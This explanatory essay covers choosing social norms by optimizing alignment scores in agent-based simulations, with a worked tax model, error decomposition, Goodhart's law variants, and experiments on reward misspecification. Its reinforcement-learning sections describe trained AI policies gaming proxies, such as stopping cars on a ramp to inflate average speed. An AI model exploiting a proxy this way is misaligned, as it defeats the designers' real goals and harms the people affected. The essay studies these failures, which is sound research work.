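# Overoptimizing norms in simulation: when rules that score best in an agent-based model fail in real societies

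## How norms are chosen by simulation, and where the error enters

Norm synthesis by simulation is a method for choosing a society's rules with a computer. A researcher builds a simulated society, writes a formula to score how well its final state fits a value such as equality or fairness, and runs an optimization algorithm to search many possible sets of rules for the one with the highest score. The method came from research on multiagent systems, the part of computer science that deals with many programs, or programs and people, acting in a shared environment. Its main hazard is overoptimization, in which, past some point, the search can keep raising the score while the value it is meant to measure stops improving or declines.

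In this field, "norm" usually means a rule that a designer or an authority imposes, rather than a habit that spreads through a group, like queuing. The rule has adjustable parameters, such as the rate of a tax or the fine for breaking a parking ban. A norm system is a set of norms with every parameter fixed, so changing one tax rate from 20% to 21% gives a different norm system.

An agent-based model is a simulation in which many agents act and interact by stated rules. The program keeps a separate record of each agent's state, such as its wealth or water use, and moves time forward in steps. Patterns across the whole society result from what the individual agents do. A run is one simulated history from start to finish. Most of these models include randomness, so two runs under the same norm system usually end differently.

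*A Playground for the Value Alignment Problem* (Perello-Moragues and Noriega, 2019) recommends agent-based models for studying policy because the modeller has to state assumptions about values openly enough for others to refute them. It distinguishes a piece of the real world, an abstract model of it, and the simulated world produced by running the model. It also translates each value into indicators, such as litres used per person per day and milligrams of nitrate per litre for a water policy that aims at a safe supply. Such an indicator is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the intended value, which is what the designer wants.

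The alignment score puts the proxy on a common scale. A function f grades the final state of a run from −1, where the state strongly opposes the value, to +1, where it strongly promotes it. The score of a norm system is the average grade over runs. Choosing norms then becomes an optimization problem, which Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, state in this form:

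find the norm system N that maximizes E( f( final state of a run under N ) )

E stands for the expected value, the average over all the histories that chance could produce under N. Researchers estimate it by averaging over many runs. Grading only the final state is one option, and Montes and Sierra mention others, such as averaging over every state along the way or taking the worst one. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) also uses whole paths of states, and measures whether a norm moves the society toward states that people prefer.

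This approach takes the consequentialist view that a norm's outcomes determine whether it supports a value. Earlier work by Serramià and colleagues specified the link between norm and value by hand. Inferring the link from outcomes is more demanding and tests the link instead of assuming it, but the conclusions then depend on whether the simulated outcomes are right.

### The tax model

The running example is a toy society of 200 agents that Montes and Sierra introduced in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (2021) and reused in their longer 2022 paper. Each agent starts with wealth drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 100. At every step, the program ranks the agents by wealth and divides them into five segments of 40. Each agent owes a share of its current wealth to a common fund, at a rate that depends on its segment. Ten evaders try to skip the payment at every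 step, while the other 190 agents always pay. An evader who gets caught pays the tax plus a fine, up to everything it owns. The program then adds 5% to the fund and distributes it among the agents, including the evaders.

Four norms govern this cycle. The first sets the five tax rates. The second sets the share of the fund that each segment receives, which its members split equally. The third sets the probability of catching an evader, capped at 50% to imitate the difficulties of real tax authorities, and the fourth sets the fine rate. Together the norms have twelve parameters, eleven of them free because the five shares must add up to 100%.

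The equality score uses the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. To compute it, take the absolute gap in wealth between every two agents, average the gaps, and divide by twice the mean wealth. The result is 0 when everyone owns the same and comes close to 1 when one agent owns everything. The score is

equality = 1 − 2 × Gini index

so that perfect equality gives +1. For fairness, Montes and Sierra settled on the idea that evaders should end up poor:

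fairness = 2 × (share of evaders in the poorest segment) − 1

The starting position provides a check on both formulas. Wealth spread evenly between 0 and 100 has a Gini index of one third, which gives an equality score of about 0.33. One evader in five should begin in the poorest fifth, which gives a fairness score of about −0.6. Montes and Sierra report 0.34 and −0.59 for a baseline in which the norms have no effect.

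The search uses a genetic algorithm, a method that imitates breeding. It keeps a population of 100 candidate norm systems, scores each one on 500 runs of 10 steps, blends the parameters of high scorers to make the next generation, and carries the five best over unchanged. It stops once a candidate scores above 0.9, after 50 rounds without progress, or after 500 rounds in all. The "optimal" norms are therefore the best the search found before it stopped, and better ones may exist.

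| | Selected for equality | Selected for fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rates, poorest to richest segment | 20%, 29%, 26%, 35%, 27% | 1%, 30%, 37%, 72%, 66% |
| Shares of the fund, poorest to richest segment | 20%, 22%, 19%, 26%, 13% | 2%, 23%, 42%, 24%, 9% |
| Chance of catching an evader | 44% | 45% |
| Fine rate | 61% | 56% |
| Alignment score | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Score without norms | 0.34 | −0.59 |

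An equality score of 0.95 corresponds to an average Gini index of 0.025, which is almost perfect equality. A fairness score of 0.93 means that on average 96.5% of the evaders finish in the poorest fifth. The rates look stranger given that the 72% is levied on everything an agent owns, at each of the ten steps.

Montes and Sierra say that their model bears only a remote resemblance to real tax codes and that they do not intend it as a reliable picture of tax policy. It is a good example because they published every step, from the formula for the value to the winning parameters. But they end their 2021 paper by hoping that the approach will help with automated policy analysis and design, and they list real policy problems as future work in the follow-up paper.

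### The method in 2025 and 2026

Tax design is still the favourite test case, but language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) are now used as the planners. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a language model proposes tax schedules for a simulated population and revises them based on the results. Its schedule raised simulated social welfare by 93% over the United States baseline, while a grid search based on the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula for optimal taxes raised it by 114%. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports the opposite ranking, with the language-model planner ahead of the Saez framework. The two papers use different simulated economies, so both results may be correct, but a finance ministry comparing the planners would reach a different conclusion depending on which simulator it used. A third planner, in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025), resets taxes every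 100 steps of a 1,000-step episode and aims to maximise equality multiplied by productivity. All three papers report gains on a score computed inside the simulation.

Other researchers have extended the method. *Multi-Value Alignment in NorMAS* (2023) searches for norms that serve several values at once, in toy tax scenarios with two and five values. *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (2026) studies societies of language-model agents and generates norms partly by prompting a language model to write a norm with a trigger, an enforcement path and an appeal path. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, learn the scoring function from preferences between pairs of behaviours, partly because formulas for values are so often misspecified. Ajmeri, De Vos and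 colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, propose research on the fit between norms and values in systems that combine people and organizations with artificial agents.

The basic method has changed little. Sierra's 2025 conference keynote, *Machines that now what matters*, presented it as a loop: define the variables of the society, define the norms, define the values, optimize, analyse the winning norms, and return to defining the norms. The example was again the tax model. No step in the loop measures the society that will live under the norms.

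### Three errors between the score and the value

Suppose now that an authority does want to introduce a norm system N. Four numbers matter, all on the scale from −1 to +1:

- Ŝ(N), the estimated score, is the average over the runs that the researcher actually made.
- S(N), the expected score in the simulator, is what that average would approach over an endless number of runs.
- R(N) is the same score in the real society: the expected result if the authority introduced N and applied the same formula to real people.
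- V(N) is the intended value that N would deliver there, put on the same scale.

The researcher knows the first number and cares about the last. Insert the other two between them and the gap splits into three parts:

Ŝ(N) − V(N) = (Ŝ(N) − S(N)) + (S(N) − R(N)) + (R(N) − V(N))

The first bracket is sampling error, the second simulator error, and the third proxy error. The middle terms cancel, so the identity holds for every norm system and every simulator. In an invented example, a schedule of fines for a small town scores 0.90 over 500 runs and would score 0.88 over infinitely many. The same formula would give 0.60 in the town itself, and the townspeople would rate the fairness of the result at 0.35. The sampling error is 0.02, the simulator error 0.28 and the proxy error 0.25, so the score overstates the value by 0.55.

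This split is useful because each part calls for a different kind of evidence. More runs shrink the sampling error, and the researcher can estimate its size from the runs themselves. Finding the simulator error takes data on how real people behave under the norms, or under something close to them. Proxy error would remain even with a perfect simulator, because it is the difference between what the formula measures and the value it is meant to measure, and only people's judgments about the outcome can reveal it. The errors may also have opposite signs and cancel, so a small total gap does not prove that every part is small.

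V(N) is the least reliable of the four numbers. Scoring fairness from −1 to +1 requires a convention, such as a survey with fixed wording, and people who disagree about fairness will disagree about V(N). Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues handle a related difficulty by assuming that groups in a society nearly agree on what each value means but weigh the values differently. Where that assumption fails, each group has its own V(N) and its own proxy error.

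For the tax model, the last two errors have no definite size because no real society corresponds to it, but their likely sources are visible. The simulator leaves out deterrence, since evaders evade whatever the fine. The fairness formula counts only where the evaders finish and leaves out what happens to the other 190 agents. Simulator error might be quite small on a platform where every participant is a program and the host can enforce each rule perfectly, but a country is much harder to simulate accurately.

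### Why the winner's errors lean upward

Simulation errors can lead to the wrong choice when they differ between norm systems, because picking the highest score tends to favor systems whose scores are overstated the most. An error that is the same for every system doesn't affect the ranking. If a simulator overstates every score by 0.2, the authority will expect more fairness than it gets, but it will still rank the systems correctly.

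Write e(N) for the total gap, so that Ŝ(N) = V(N) + e(N). Call the selected norms W, and let B be the candidate that would in fact deliver most of the intended value. The search returned W, so W scored at least as high as B:

V(W) + e(W) ≥ V(B) + e(B)

Rearranging gives

e(W) − e(B) ≥ V(B) − V(W) ≥ 0

The left side is the amount by which the error of the winner, W, exceeds that of the best candidate, B. The right side is the value the society loses by getting W instead of B. So a search that scored B can pick worse norms only when W's error exceeds B's by at least the value lost.

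That inequality alone does not make the winner's error positive, since B's error might be far below zero. But when errors vary between candidates, picking the highest score favors candidates with positive errors. If all candidates deliver the same value and a separate coin toss gives each an error of +0.1 or −0.1, a single candidate has an expected error of zero. The better of two has an error of +0.1 unless both tosses came up negative, which happens one time in four, so its expected error is +0.05. The best of ten has an expected error of almost +0.1. A genetic algorithm with a population of 100 can compare thousands of candidates.

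Real candidates are less independent than coins. Sampling error changes with each new batch of runs, but a norm system's simulator error and proxy error stay the same. If simulator error is large and positive in one region of the parameter space, the norm systems there score well every time, so the algorithm breeds from them and produces more candidates in the same region. Extra runs reproduce the high scores but do not reduce the simulator error.

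El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyzed a closely related case mathematically. They treat a measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy, M = G + ξ, and ask how well M still tracks G among the candidates with the highest M. When the discrepancy does not depend on the goal, the answer depends on how often the discrepancy takes extreme values. If it follows a bell curve, the correlation among top scorers falls toward zero extremely slowly. With thicker tails, the goal can level off while the measure keeps rising, which they call the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, the discrepancy has thicker power-law tails than the goal, the correlation turns negative, and further selection makes the goal worse. Their rule of thumb for thick-tailed cases is that even a measure that correlates with the goal at 0.99 may mislead anyone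 who selects more strictly than the top 14%.

Those figures do not carry over directly to norms, because alignment scores lie between −1 and +1, so no error can exceed 2 and the tails cannot be unlimited. Another result from El-Mhamdi and Hoang probably matters more here. When the spread of the discrepancy does depend on the goal, hard optimization drifts toward the outcomes whose errors have the thickest tails. For norms, this means it drifts toward the policies for which the simulator and the formula are least reliable.

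### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that produce this result and often work together.

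The *regressional* variant is the selection effect from the coin example, in which selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise. Among ten thousand schedules of littering fines, the one with the cleanest simulated streets scored best partly because of lucky runs. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, compares this to picking basketball players by height alone. It considers this the easiest variant to overcome, since Bayesian statistics can discount a high score for its noise, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant hold that nobody can avoid it. The two views are compatible because the discount corrects the forecast, and sometimes the ranking, but an inexact measure still diverges from the goal at the highest scores.

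In the *extremal* variant, optimization selects a rule in a range where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, a modeller might fit agents' behaviour to data on wealth taxes of 1% or 2%, and the search might then select a rate of 72%. Sometimes the fitted relationship was too simple, but the data covered too narrow a range to show it. In other cases the society works differently beyond some threshold, and the change can be sharp and therefore hard to anticipate from ordinary conditions.

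In the *causal* variant, the authority's intervention breaks the link between measure and goal. Towns with few complaints against the police may well have better police, but a norm requiring a fee for each complaint lowers the count without improving the police.

The *adversarial* variant arises because people have goals of their own. If a norm pays generous benefits to the poorest segment, some wealthy households will register their property in a cousin's name to qualify.

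Of these four mechanisms, sampling error involves only the regressional one, while proxy error can involve any of them. Simulator error often involves the extremal and adversarial mechanisms, which a simulator can easily hide. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies the same categories to reward models (models trained to predict human judgments and then used as the target in training an AI system). It sets the adversarial mechanism aside because the AI models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate anything. The agents in the tax model are even simpler, since each one either always pays or always evades, regardless of which norm system the search tries.

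## Writing the alignment score

The tax model shows that part of a value's meaning can get lost when a designer turns it into a formula. The norms selected for equality and the norms selected for fairness both score above 0.9, but few people would call their effects equal or fair.

### What the winning tax norms do

Montes and Sierra show with a sample run that, under the norms selected for equality, most of the ten evaders become the richest agents in the society. This is probably because evaders escape detection 56% of the time, and when they do, they pay nothing into the fund but still collect a share of it. Law-abiding agents each pay between 20% and 35% of their wealth at every step and get back a fairly even share, so their fortunes converge.

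This barely changes the equality score, because ten agents among 200 contribute little to an average over all pairs. Suppose 190 taxpayers own 100 each and ten evaders own 150 each. The Gini index is then 0.023 and the equality score is 0.95 out of a maximum of 1, the same as the published optimum.

The norms selected for fairness have a different fault. Only ten agents are evaders, so at least 30 of the 40 agents in the poorest segment have always paid their taxes. Yet the norms give this segment 2% of the fund to share, while the middle segment, which is the same size, gets 42%. Montes and Sierra report that these norms impoverish many law-abiding agents, most of whom end up in the lower half of the wealth range.

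They suggest that the norms work by taxing the upper segments heavily, because undetected evaders gather there, and moving the money to the middle, where most agents are law-abiding. The bottom segment pays 1% and receives almost nothing, so an evader who falls into it has little chance of moving back up.

Montes and Sierra offer this as an interpretation, and their measurements qualify it. They measured each norm's contribution by its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. They switched all the norms off, switched them back on one at a time in every possible order, and averaged the rise in the score that each norm brought. Together, the fairness norms raise the score by 1.52 over the baseline. Catching evaders accounts for 0.46 of that, redistribution for 0.45, the fine for 0.42 and the tax rates for 0.19. More than half of the gain comes from the two norms that target only evaders.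 Starving the bottom segment also contributes, and it is the part that hurts people who did nothing wrong.

### Scoring the norms on other values

Cross-scoring can catch such side effects by grading the selected norms with formulas for values that the search ignored. Montes and Sierra did this for their optima. They also ran two searches that used both values at once. One maximised the product of the two scores (made negative if both scores were negative), and the other maximised the lower of the two average scores.

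| Norms selected for | Chance of catching an evader | Fine rate | Equality score | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 44% | 61% | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 45% | 56% | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Product of the two | 31% | 77% | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Lower of the two | 45% | 85% | 0.74 | 0.74 |

In the first row, cross-scoring does its job. Nothing about the 0.95 suggests a problem, and the −0.28 does.

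The fairness score of −0.28 is easy to misread as a sign that the equality norms made the society fairer, because the score without any norms is −0.59. A score of −0.28 means that 36% of the evaders finish in the poorest segment, up from about 20% without norms. The authority probably caught these evaders in the last step or two, since one fine is enough to put an agent in the poorest segment when everyone else owns nearly the same amount. The formula doesn't account for where the other evaders finish, and most of them finish at the top.

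The second row is more worrying because the cross-score looks good. The fairness norms score 0.60 on equality, well above the 0.34 of a society without norms, and Montes and Sierra describe this as a purely collateral effect. Yet these are the norms that impoverish law-abiding agents. Neither formula measures how those agents fare, so no amount of cross-scoring on these two values would reveal the harm. It shows up in a plot of every agent's wealth at the end of a run. A third formula might have caught it too, for example

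protection of taxpayers = 1 − 2 × (share of law-abiding agents who finish poorer than they began)

but somebody has to think of the formula first.

Nobody can judge how a norm system will score on fairness from how harshly it treats evaders. The norms with the heaviest fine, 85%, score only 0.74 on fairness, while the norms selected for the product score 0.88 with a lower fine and a much lower chance of catching anyone. Heavy fines may still be useful, because the tax rates differ as well, and a search that maximises the lower of two scores gains nothing from pushing fairness above equality.

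### Values that nobody wrote down

The equality formula ignores how much wealth a society has, an omission even a careful designer might miss. The Gini index depends only on relative wealth, so a society in which everyone owns 1 unit gets the same perfect score as one in which everyone owns 1,000. This does no harm in the tax model, because the fund always grows and no money leaves the society. But in a model where people work less as taxes rise, a search could select norms that make everybody equally poor.

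*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that designers routinely cannot specify their goals completely and should plan for the gap. It compares the problem to writing contracts, which economists expect to be incomplete because covering every contingency is too costly or impossible. One remedy it takes from contract theory is planned renegotiation, in which the parties sign an incomplete contract and expect to revise it as they learn more.

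*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine that optimizes a proxy for a person's utility. The person's utility depends on several attributes of the world, the proxy leaves out some of them, and resources are limited. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimizing any such proxy indefinitely drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. An earlier version of its supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), assumes that nobody can list every aspect of the world that people care about.

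An invented example shows how this can happen. A town has 100 hours of inspection a week to divide between parking (p) and restaurant hygiene (h), and the benefit to residents is

U = ln(p) + ln(h), with p + h = 100

where ln is the natural logarithm. The score counts only p. Raising p from 20 to 50 hours improves the score and also lifts U from 7.4 to 7.8, so at first the proxy works. At 99 hours U has dropped to 4.6. At 99.99 hours it is about 0, and at 99.9999 hours it is −4.6. The last hour of parking inspection adds almost nothing to the score and does most of the damage.

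Three features of the example produce this result, and real norms share them to different degrees. The first is that parking and hygiene compete for the same hours. Norms often compete for money, staff or public patience. In the tax model, for example, money the fund pays to the middle segment can't go to the bottom one. But some norms improve several things together. If clearer road signs reduce both accidents and fines, a score that counts only accidents does no harm by omitting fines.

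The result also assumes that optimization continues without limit. A search over tax rates between 0% and 100% that stops at a score of 0.9 doesn't meet this assumption, so for this search the result is a warning about the direction of the effect and doesn't estimate the size of the loss.

Finally, U has no lower bound. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) says roughly that the theorem applies if some region of the space is arbitrarily bad. Alignment scores cannot fall below −1, but that limit comes from the scale and doesn't limit how much the norms can harm someone. NeurIPS accepted the paper, though the meta-review (2020) lists the theorem's applicability to real settings among the reviewers' concerns. For norms, the theorem is probably most useful as a reason to ask whether each omitted value draws on the same resource as the values in the score.

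### Experiments with faulty scores

The theorem doesn't show how often faulty scores do harm in practice. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. For each task they wrote a "true" reward and a slightly different proxy, trained the program on the proxy, and measured how the true reward changed as the program grew more capable. They varied capability mostly by changing the size of the neural network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

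The four environments were a highway simulator, a pandemic simulator, a simulator of a diabetic patient's blood sugar, and an Atari game. Five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward. In four of those five, the program behaved acceptably up to some network size, but beyond that size it switched to a different kind of behaviour and the true reward fell sharply.

Pan and colleagues sorted the proxies by type of mistake. Four included the right terms but gave them the wrong weights, and only one of these caused the true reward to drop as the networks grew. Four measured the goal in a different way, such as by speed instead of travel time, and three of these caused a drop. The ninth measured the right thing in too small an area and also caused a drop. Nine cases are too few for a general rule, but they suggest that a designer should worry more about what a score measures than about its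 exact weights. However, one misweighted proxy, in the Atari game, did no harm as the networks grew but eventually lowered the true reward when training ran longer.

In the traffic case, cars on a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway. The program controls some self-driving cars, and simulated humans drive the rest. The true goal is a short average commute, and the proxy is high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their own cars on the ramp and never merged. Highway traffic then flowed freely, and because highway cars greatly outnumbered ramp cars, the average speed rose. As an invented example, suppose 20 cars all drive at 25 metres per second. If two of them stop and never arrive while the other 18 speed up to 30, the average speed rises to 27.

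The pandemic case is closer to norm design because the program sets rules for a population. Each day it receives test results and decides whether to tighten, loosen or keep the current restrictions, which come in five stages. The true reward penalizes health, economic and political harm, but the proxy leaves out the political harm. Larger networks learned to impose restrictions earlier than smaller ones did. Both parts of the proxy improved, because hospitals were emptier and the smaller outbreak kept the average level of restriction low. But the networks imposed strict rules while the public could see few signs of illness, which Pan and colleagues consider likely to provoke unrest.

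Whether this counts as a failure depends on how much weight political cost deserves. Some epidemiologists would call the early lockdown the better policy. The researchers wrote the true reward in these experiments as a formula too, so they measured the gap between two formulas. The blood sugar case shows how much the choice of true reward matters. Pan and colleagues treated the patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true goal, and a later paper that reuses their simulator swaps the two.

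They also found that the proxy and the true reward had a clear positive correlation in most cases, even when the program trained on the proxy did badly on the true reward. The correlation was negative only when speed replaced commute time. Very high correlations did go with good behaviour. But a designer who samples some ordinary norm systems and finds that the score mostly agrees with people's judgments has not ruled out much of the risk that a search using that score will go wrong.

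Bad policies were also hard to notice afterwards without access to the true reward. Pan and colleagues tried several automatic detectors that compare a policy's actions with those of a trusted one. Every detector did poorly on at least one task, where it had less than a 60% chance of ranking a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

These 2022 experiments used small networks in simulators, so the network sizes at which behaviour changed mean little now. Unlike reinforcement learning, a norm search fixes a dozen parameters in advance and cannot respond to events day by day. It therefore probably has fewer ways to exploit a score, though the tax model shows that some exist even with only twelve parameters.

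### One name for several measures

So far the score has been a single formula, but different parts of a research program often compute "the same" outcome in different ways. Zhang, Nie and Zhao (2026), in *Metric Aggregation Divergence*, describe how this happens when researchers optimize policies with agent-based models. One piece of code searches for policies, a second compares the finalists, and a third calculates confidence intervals. If the first uses average welfare over a run, the second uses welfare at the last step, and the third uses a rolling average, each stage looks fine when checked separately, but the winning policy may not be the best by any of the three measures.

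Two invented schedules of parking fines show how the ranking can depend on whether the score uses average or final compliance. Under schedule A, compliance in three successive months is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Under schedule B, it is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. A has the higher average, 0.6 to 0.5, but B has higher compliance in the final month, 0.9 to 0.7.

It can also matter whether we average across runs before or after taking the lower score. Suppose half the runs score 1 on equality and 0 on fairness, and the other half do the reverse. Both averages are 0.5, so the lower average is 0.5. But the lower score in every run is 0, so the average of the lower scores is 0. When Montes and Sierra define their search for the best compromise, they point out that the two calculations are not equivalent.

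Zhang and colleagues inspected the code of EpidemiOptim, a published toolbox for choosing epidemic policies, to see whether this matters outside invented examples. Its search averages costs over 30 random runs and keeps the policies that no other policy beats on every cost. A second stage re-evaluates these policies with their own randomness switched off. A third stage adds up the rescaled costs and picks the policy with the lowest total, although the search never used that total.

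They then built a minimal replica of this structure, using a simple epidemic model with two policy parameters, the threshold that triggers restrictions and how strict those restrictions are. In 64.2% of 500 independent searches, the best policy differed between the first and last stages. The policies were similar, though. All imposed nearly the strictest restrictions available, and their triggers, which averaged about 2%, differed by an average of 0.44 percentage points. The 64.2% figure counts any change in the best policy, whatever its consequences. The two stages differ in both randomness and how they combine costs, so the figure doesn't show how much each contributes to the disagreement.

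A second test ran a toy ecological model with 300 random seeds. In 83% of them, inconsistent measures produced a different winner than a single shared measure would have. That winner had lower average welfare and a Gini index 0.05 higher. In a third test, which simulated a business setting, both approaches produced the same winner in each of 300 seeds. The final and average measures ranked the policies almost identically in that test, with a rank correlation of 0.991.

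The null result fits their explanation that the danger depends on how differently two measures rank the candidates. In their experiments, that difference had about four times as much influence as random noise, so more runs would not have helped. They also infer that outcomes that move steadily in one direction are safe. That may hold for the models they tested, but it does not hold in general, because compliance rises every month under both parking schedules and the measures still disagree.

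Such small models show that the problem can occur in code with a realistic structure, and what makes it better or worse. They do not measure how often it has changed a real recommendation, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the 83% is typical. The closest the researchers come to a real case is a published study of lake pollution. They compared its recommended policy with the one that a shared rule would select from the same candidates. The shared rule's policy met the combined targets for economic benefit and reliability in 55% of simulated futures, compared with 40% for the published policy. But the published policy was chosen for its reliability, which was higher, at 1.00 against 0.90. The choice of criterion therefore matters, though the comparison does not settle which policy the lake's users should want.

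Zhang and colleagues propose writing the measure once, as a single function that every stage has to call. This eliminated the disagreement in the epidemic replica and increased running time by about 3%. They acknowledge that the function can still be the wrong one. In the tax model, a shared function would have made the fairness score perfectly consistent without making it any fairer.

### Repairing a score with human feedback

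If a score will always leave something out, the designer needs a way to correct it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that letting the person update the proxy over time can lead to better outcomes. The usual way to do this is by hand: optimize, look at the result, change the formula and start again. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate part of that loop. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the designer's formula and learns a correction to add to it:

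repaired score = original score + correction

The correction starts at zero. In each round, the computer optimizes the current score and sets the resulting histories beside histories from a reference policy, such as the one already in use. People say which history of each pair they prefer, and a neural network adjusts the correction to fit their answers. The method assumes that the chance of preferring history 1 to history 2 is

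1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the repaired scores of the two histories. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and the chance approaches 100% as the first score pulls ahead.

Two further rules limit how much the correction changes the original score. If the original score already ranks a pair as people do, the correction should stay near zero. If it ranks the pair wrongly, the correction should preferably lower the score of the rejected history and leave the other unchanged. The reasoning is that most faulty scores rate some bad outcome too highly. In the tax model, for example, a panel might reject a history in which honest taxpayers sink into poverty alongside the evaders, and the method would then lower the scores of similar histories.

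Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the traffic, pandemic and blood sugar simulators that Pan and colleagues used, and on a small grid world in which a program waters tomatoes. The method matched or beat every alternative they tried, including learning a score from scratch and a simpler correction method by Cao and colleagues. It needed fewer comparisons to do well in most of the environments, though it had no clear advantage in traffic. It produced better policies than the reference policy in all four.

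The main limitation is that no people took part. The preferences came from a hidden "true" formula plus some random noise, so the experiments show that the method can recover a formula that exists, but not that real judgments about fairness are consistent enough to learn from. The results average only three random seeds. In the blood sugar simulator, optimizing the repaired score for longer than during the repair eventually made the results worse again. A repaired score is still a proxy, and a harder search can find errors that the repair never encountered.

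This kind of repair also requires many rounds of optimization, which is slow when each simulated history takes hours. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes a method that doesn't run the simulator. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and agree on a short list of measurable features, such as the number of critically ill people and the severity of restrictions. The program then generates outcomes by choosing random values for these features, collects preferences between pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two features, and uses those preferences to learn how much weight each feature should get.

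In the same three simulators, the scores learned this way usually ranked real histories more accurately than scores a language model wrote directly. The exception was one of the traffic goals, where direct prompting from a realistic description did better. Direct prompting often failed even when the model received a very detailed description of the goal, so there is reason to be cautious about asking a chatbot to write an alignment score.

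The labels again came from a formula or a language model, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can reason sensibly about imagined outcomes that may be physically impossible. Norms raise a further difficulty, because a panel's answers can't give weight to the treatment of honest taxpayers if the language models never list it as a feature. Comparing whole histories is slower, but it lets people object to something that nobody had thought to measure.

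### Checks before the search

A designer can test a score before running any search by writing out a few final states by hand and grading them. For the equality formula, these might include the society in which evaders own 50% more than everyone else, and the one in which everybody owns a single unit. For the fairness formula, one state could have every evader in the bottom segment by a margin of one coin, and another could have them there with no money, since both states get +1. If the people who will live under the norms would rank such states differently from their scores, the formula needs work, and finding this out takes an afternoon. Ordinary states are less useful here, since Pan and colleagues found that results can be bad after optimization even when agreement on ordinary behaviour is good.

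The designer should next list what the formula omits and check whether norms could raise the score by making any of those items worse. If an item depends on the same money, time or goodwill as the score, even a crude second formula is worth writing, because it can serve as a cross-score later. The designer should decide before the search how low each cross-score may fall, because it is harder to reject a norm system for scoring −0.28 on fairness after seeing that it scores 0.95 on equality.

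To check the code, Zhang and colleagues recommend naming the one function that computes the outcome, confirming that every stage calls it, and publishing it with the results. It also helps to score a few dozen random norm systems by final state, by average over the run and by worst step, then compare the three rankings. If the rankings nearly agree, the choice of scoring method matters little, at least for norm systems like those in the sample. If they don't, no simulation can settle which method to use, and the designer has to decide whether people care about where the society ends up or about what they live through on the way.

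Last, the designer should work out the highest possible score. The fairness formula can reach +1 only because the ten evaders fit into a segment of 40. With 50 evaders, at most 80% of them could finish in the poorest segment, so the maximum would be 0.6. A search set to stop at 0.9 would never reach that threshold, and a result of 0.58 would look mediocre even though it was almost the best possible.

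## Finding the simulator faults that a search can exploit

Even a good formula scores only a simulated society. The program includes many choices that nobody made for the sake of realism, such as which agent moves first in a step or when the run ends. Someone who tries three or four tax schedules by hand will probably never notice the effect of these choices. A genetic algorithm tries thousands of schedules and keeps whatever scores well, including schedules that score well only because of a quirk in the program.

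### Errors, artifacts and simplifications

*Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* (Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009) defines an error as a mismatch between what the developers think the model is and what it actually is. If a programmer means to tax all 200 agents but writes a loop that skips the last one, that is an error. A rule that replaces 2 + 2 with 5 is not an error if the programmer intended it, so reading the code is not enough to find errors.

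An artifact can arise in code that does exactly what its developers intended. Galán and colleagues divide a model's assumptions into core ones, which the developers believe matter for its purpose, and accessory ones, which they add only so that the model can run. An artifact is a significant result that comes from an accessory assumption the developers wrongly thought harmless. For example, a result might appear when agents live on a grid of squares but not on a grid of hexagons. In norm synthesis, where the results that matter are scores and rankings, a simulator artifact is a score or rank that a norm system gets because of a technical choice with no counterpart in the society.

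A deliberate simplification is an assumption the modeller knows is false but keeps because the question doesn't seem to depend on it. Xue, Zhou and colleagues give Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation as an example (*From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator*, 2025). The model helps explain how two groups can drift apart, even though Schelling used no data to set his agents' preferences or the size of their neighbourhoods. But Xue and colleagues warn that highly abstract models may offer insight without giving results that policymakers can apply directly.

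A fixed 5% return on the common fund is a harmless simplification in a model that illustrates how to score norms. But if a search uses the same model to pick a tax rate, that return may determine which rate scores best.

### A tax of 100%

Suppose the authority in the tax model takes everything every agent owns at every step and pays the fund back in equal shares. The published limits allow this, since tax rates can go up to 100%. The following calculation applies Montes and Sierra's rules by hand, but is not from their work.

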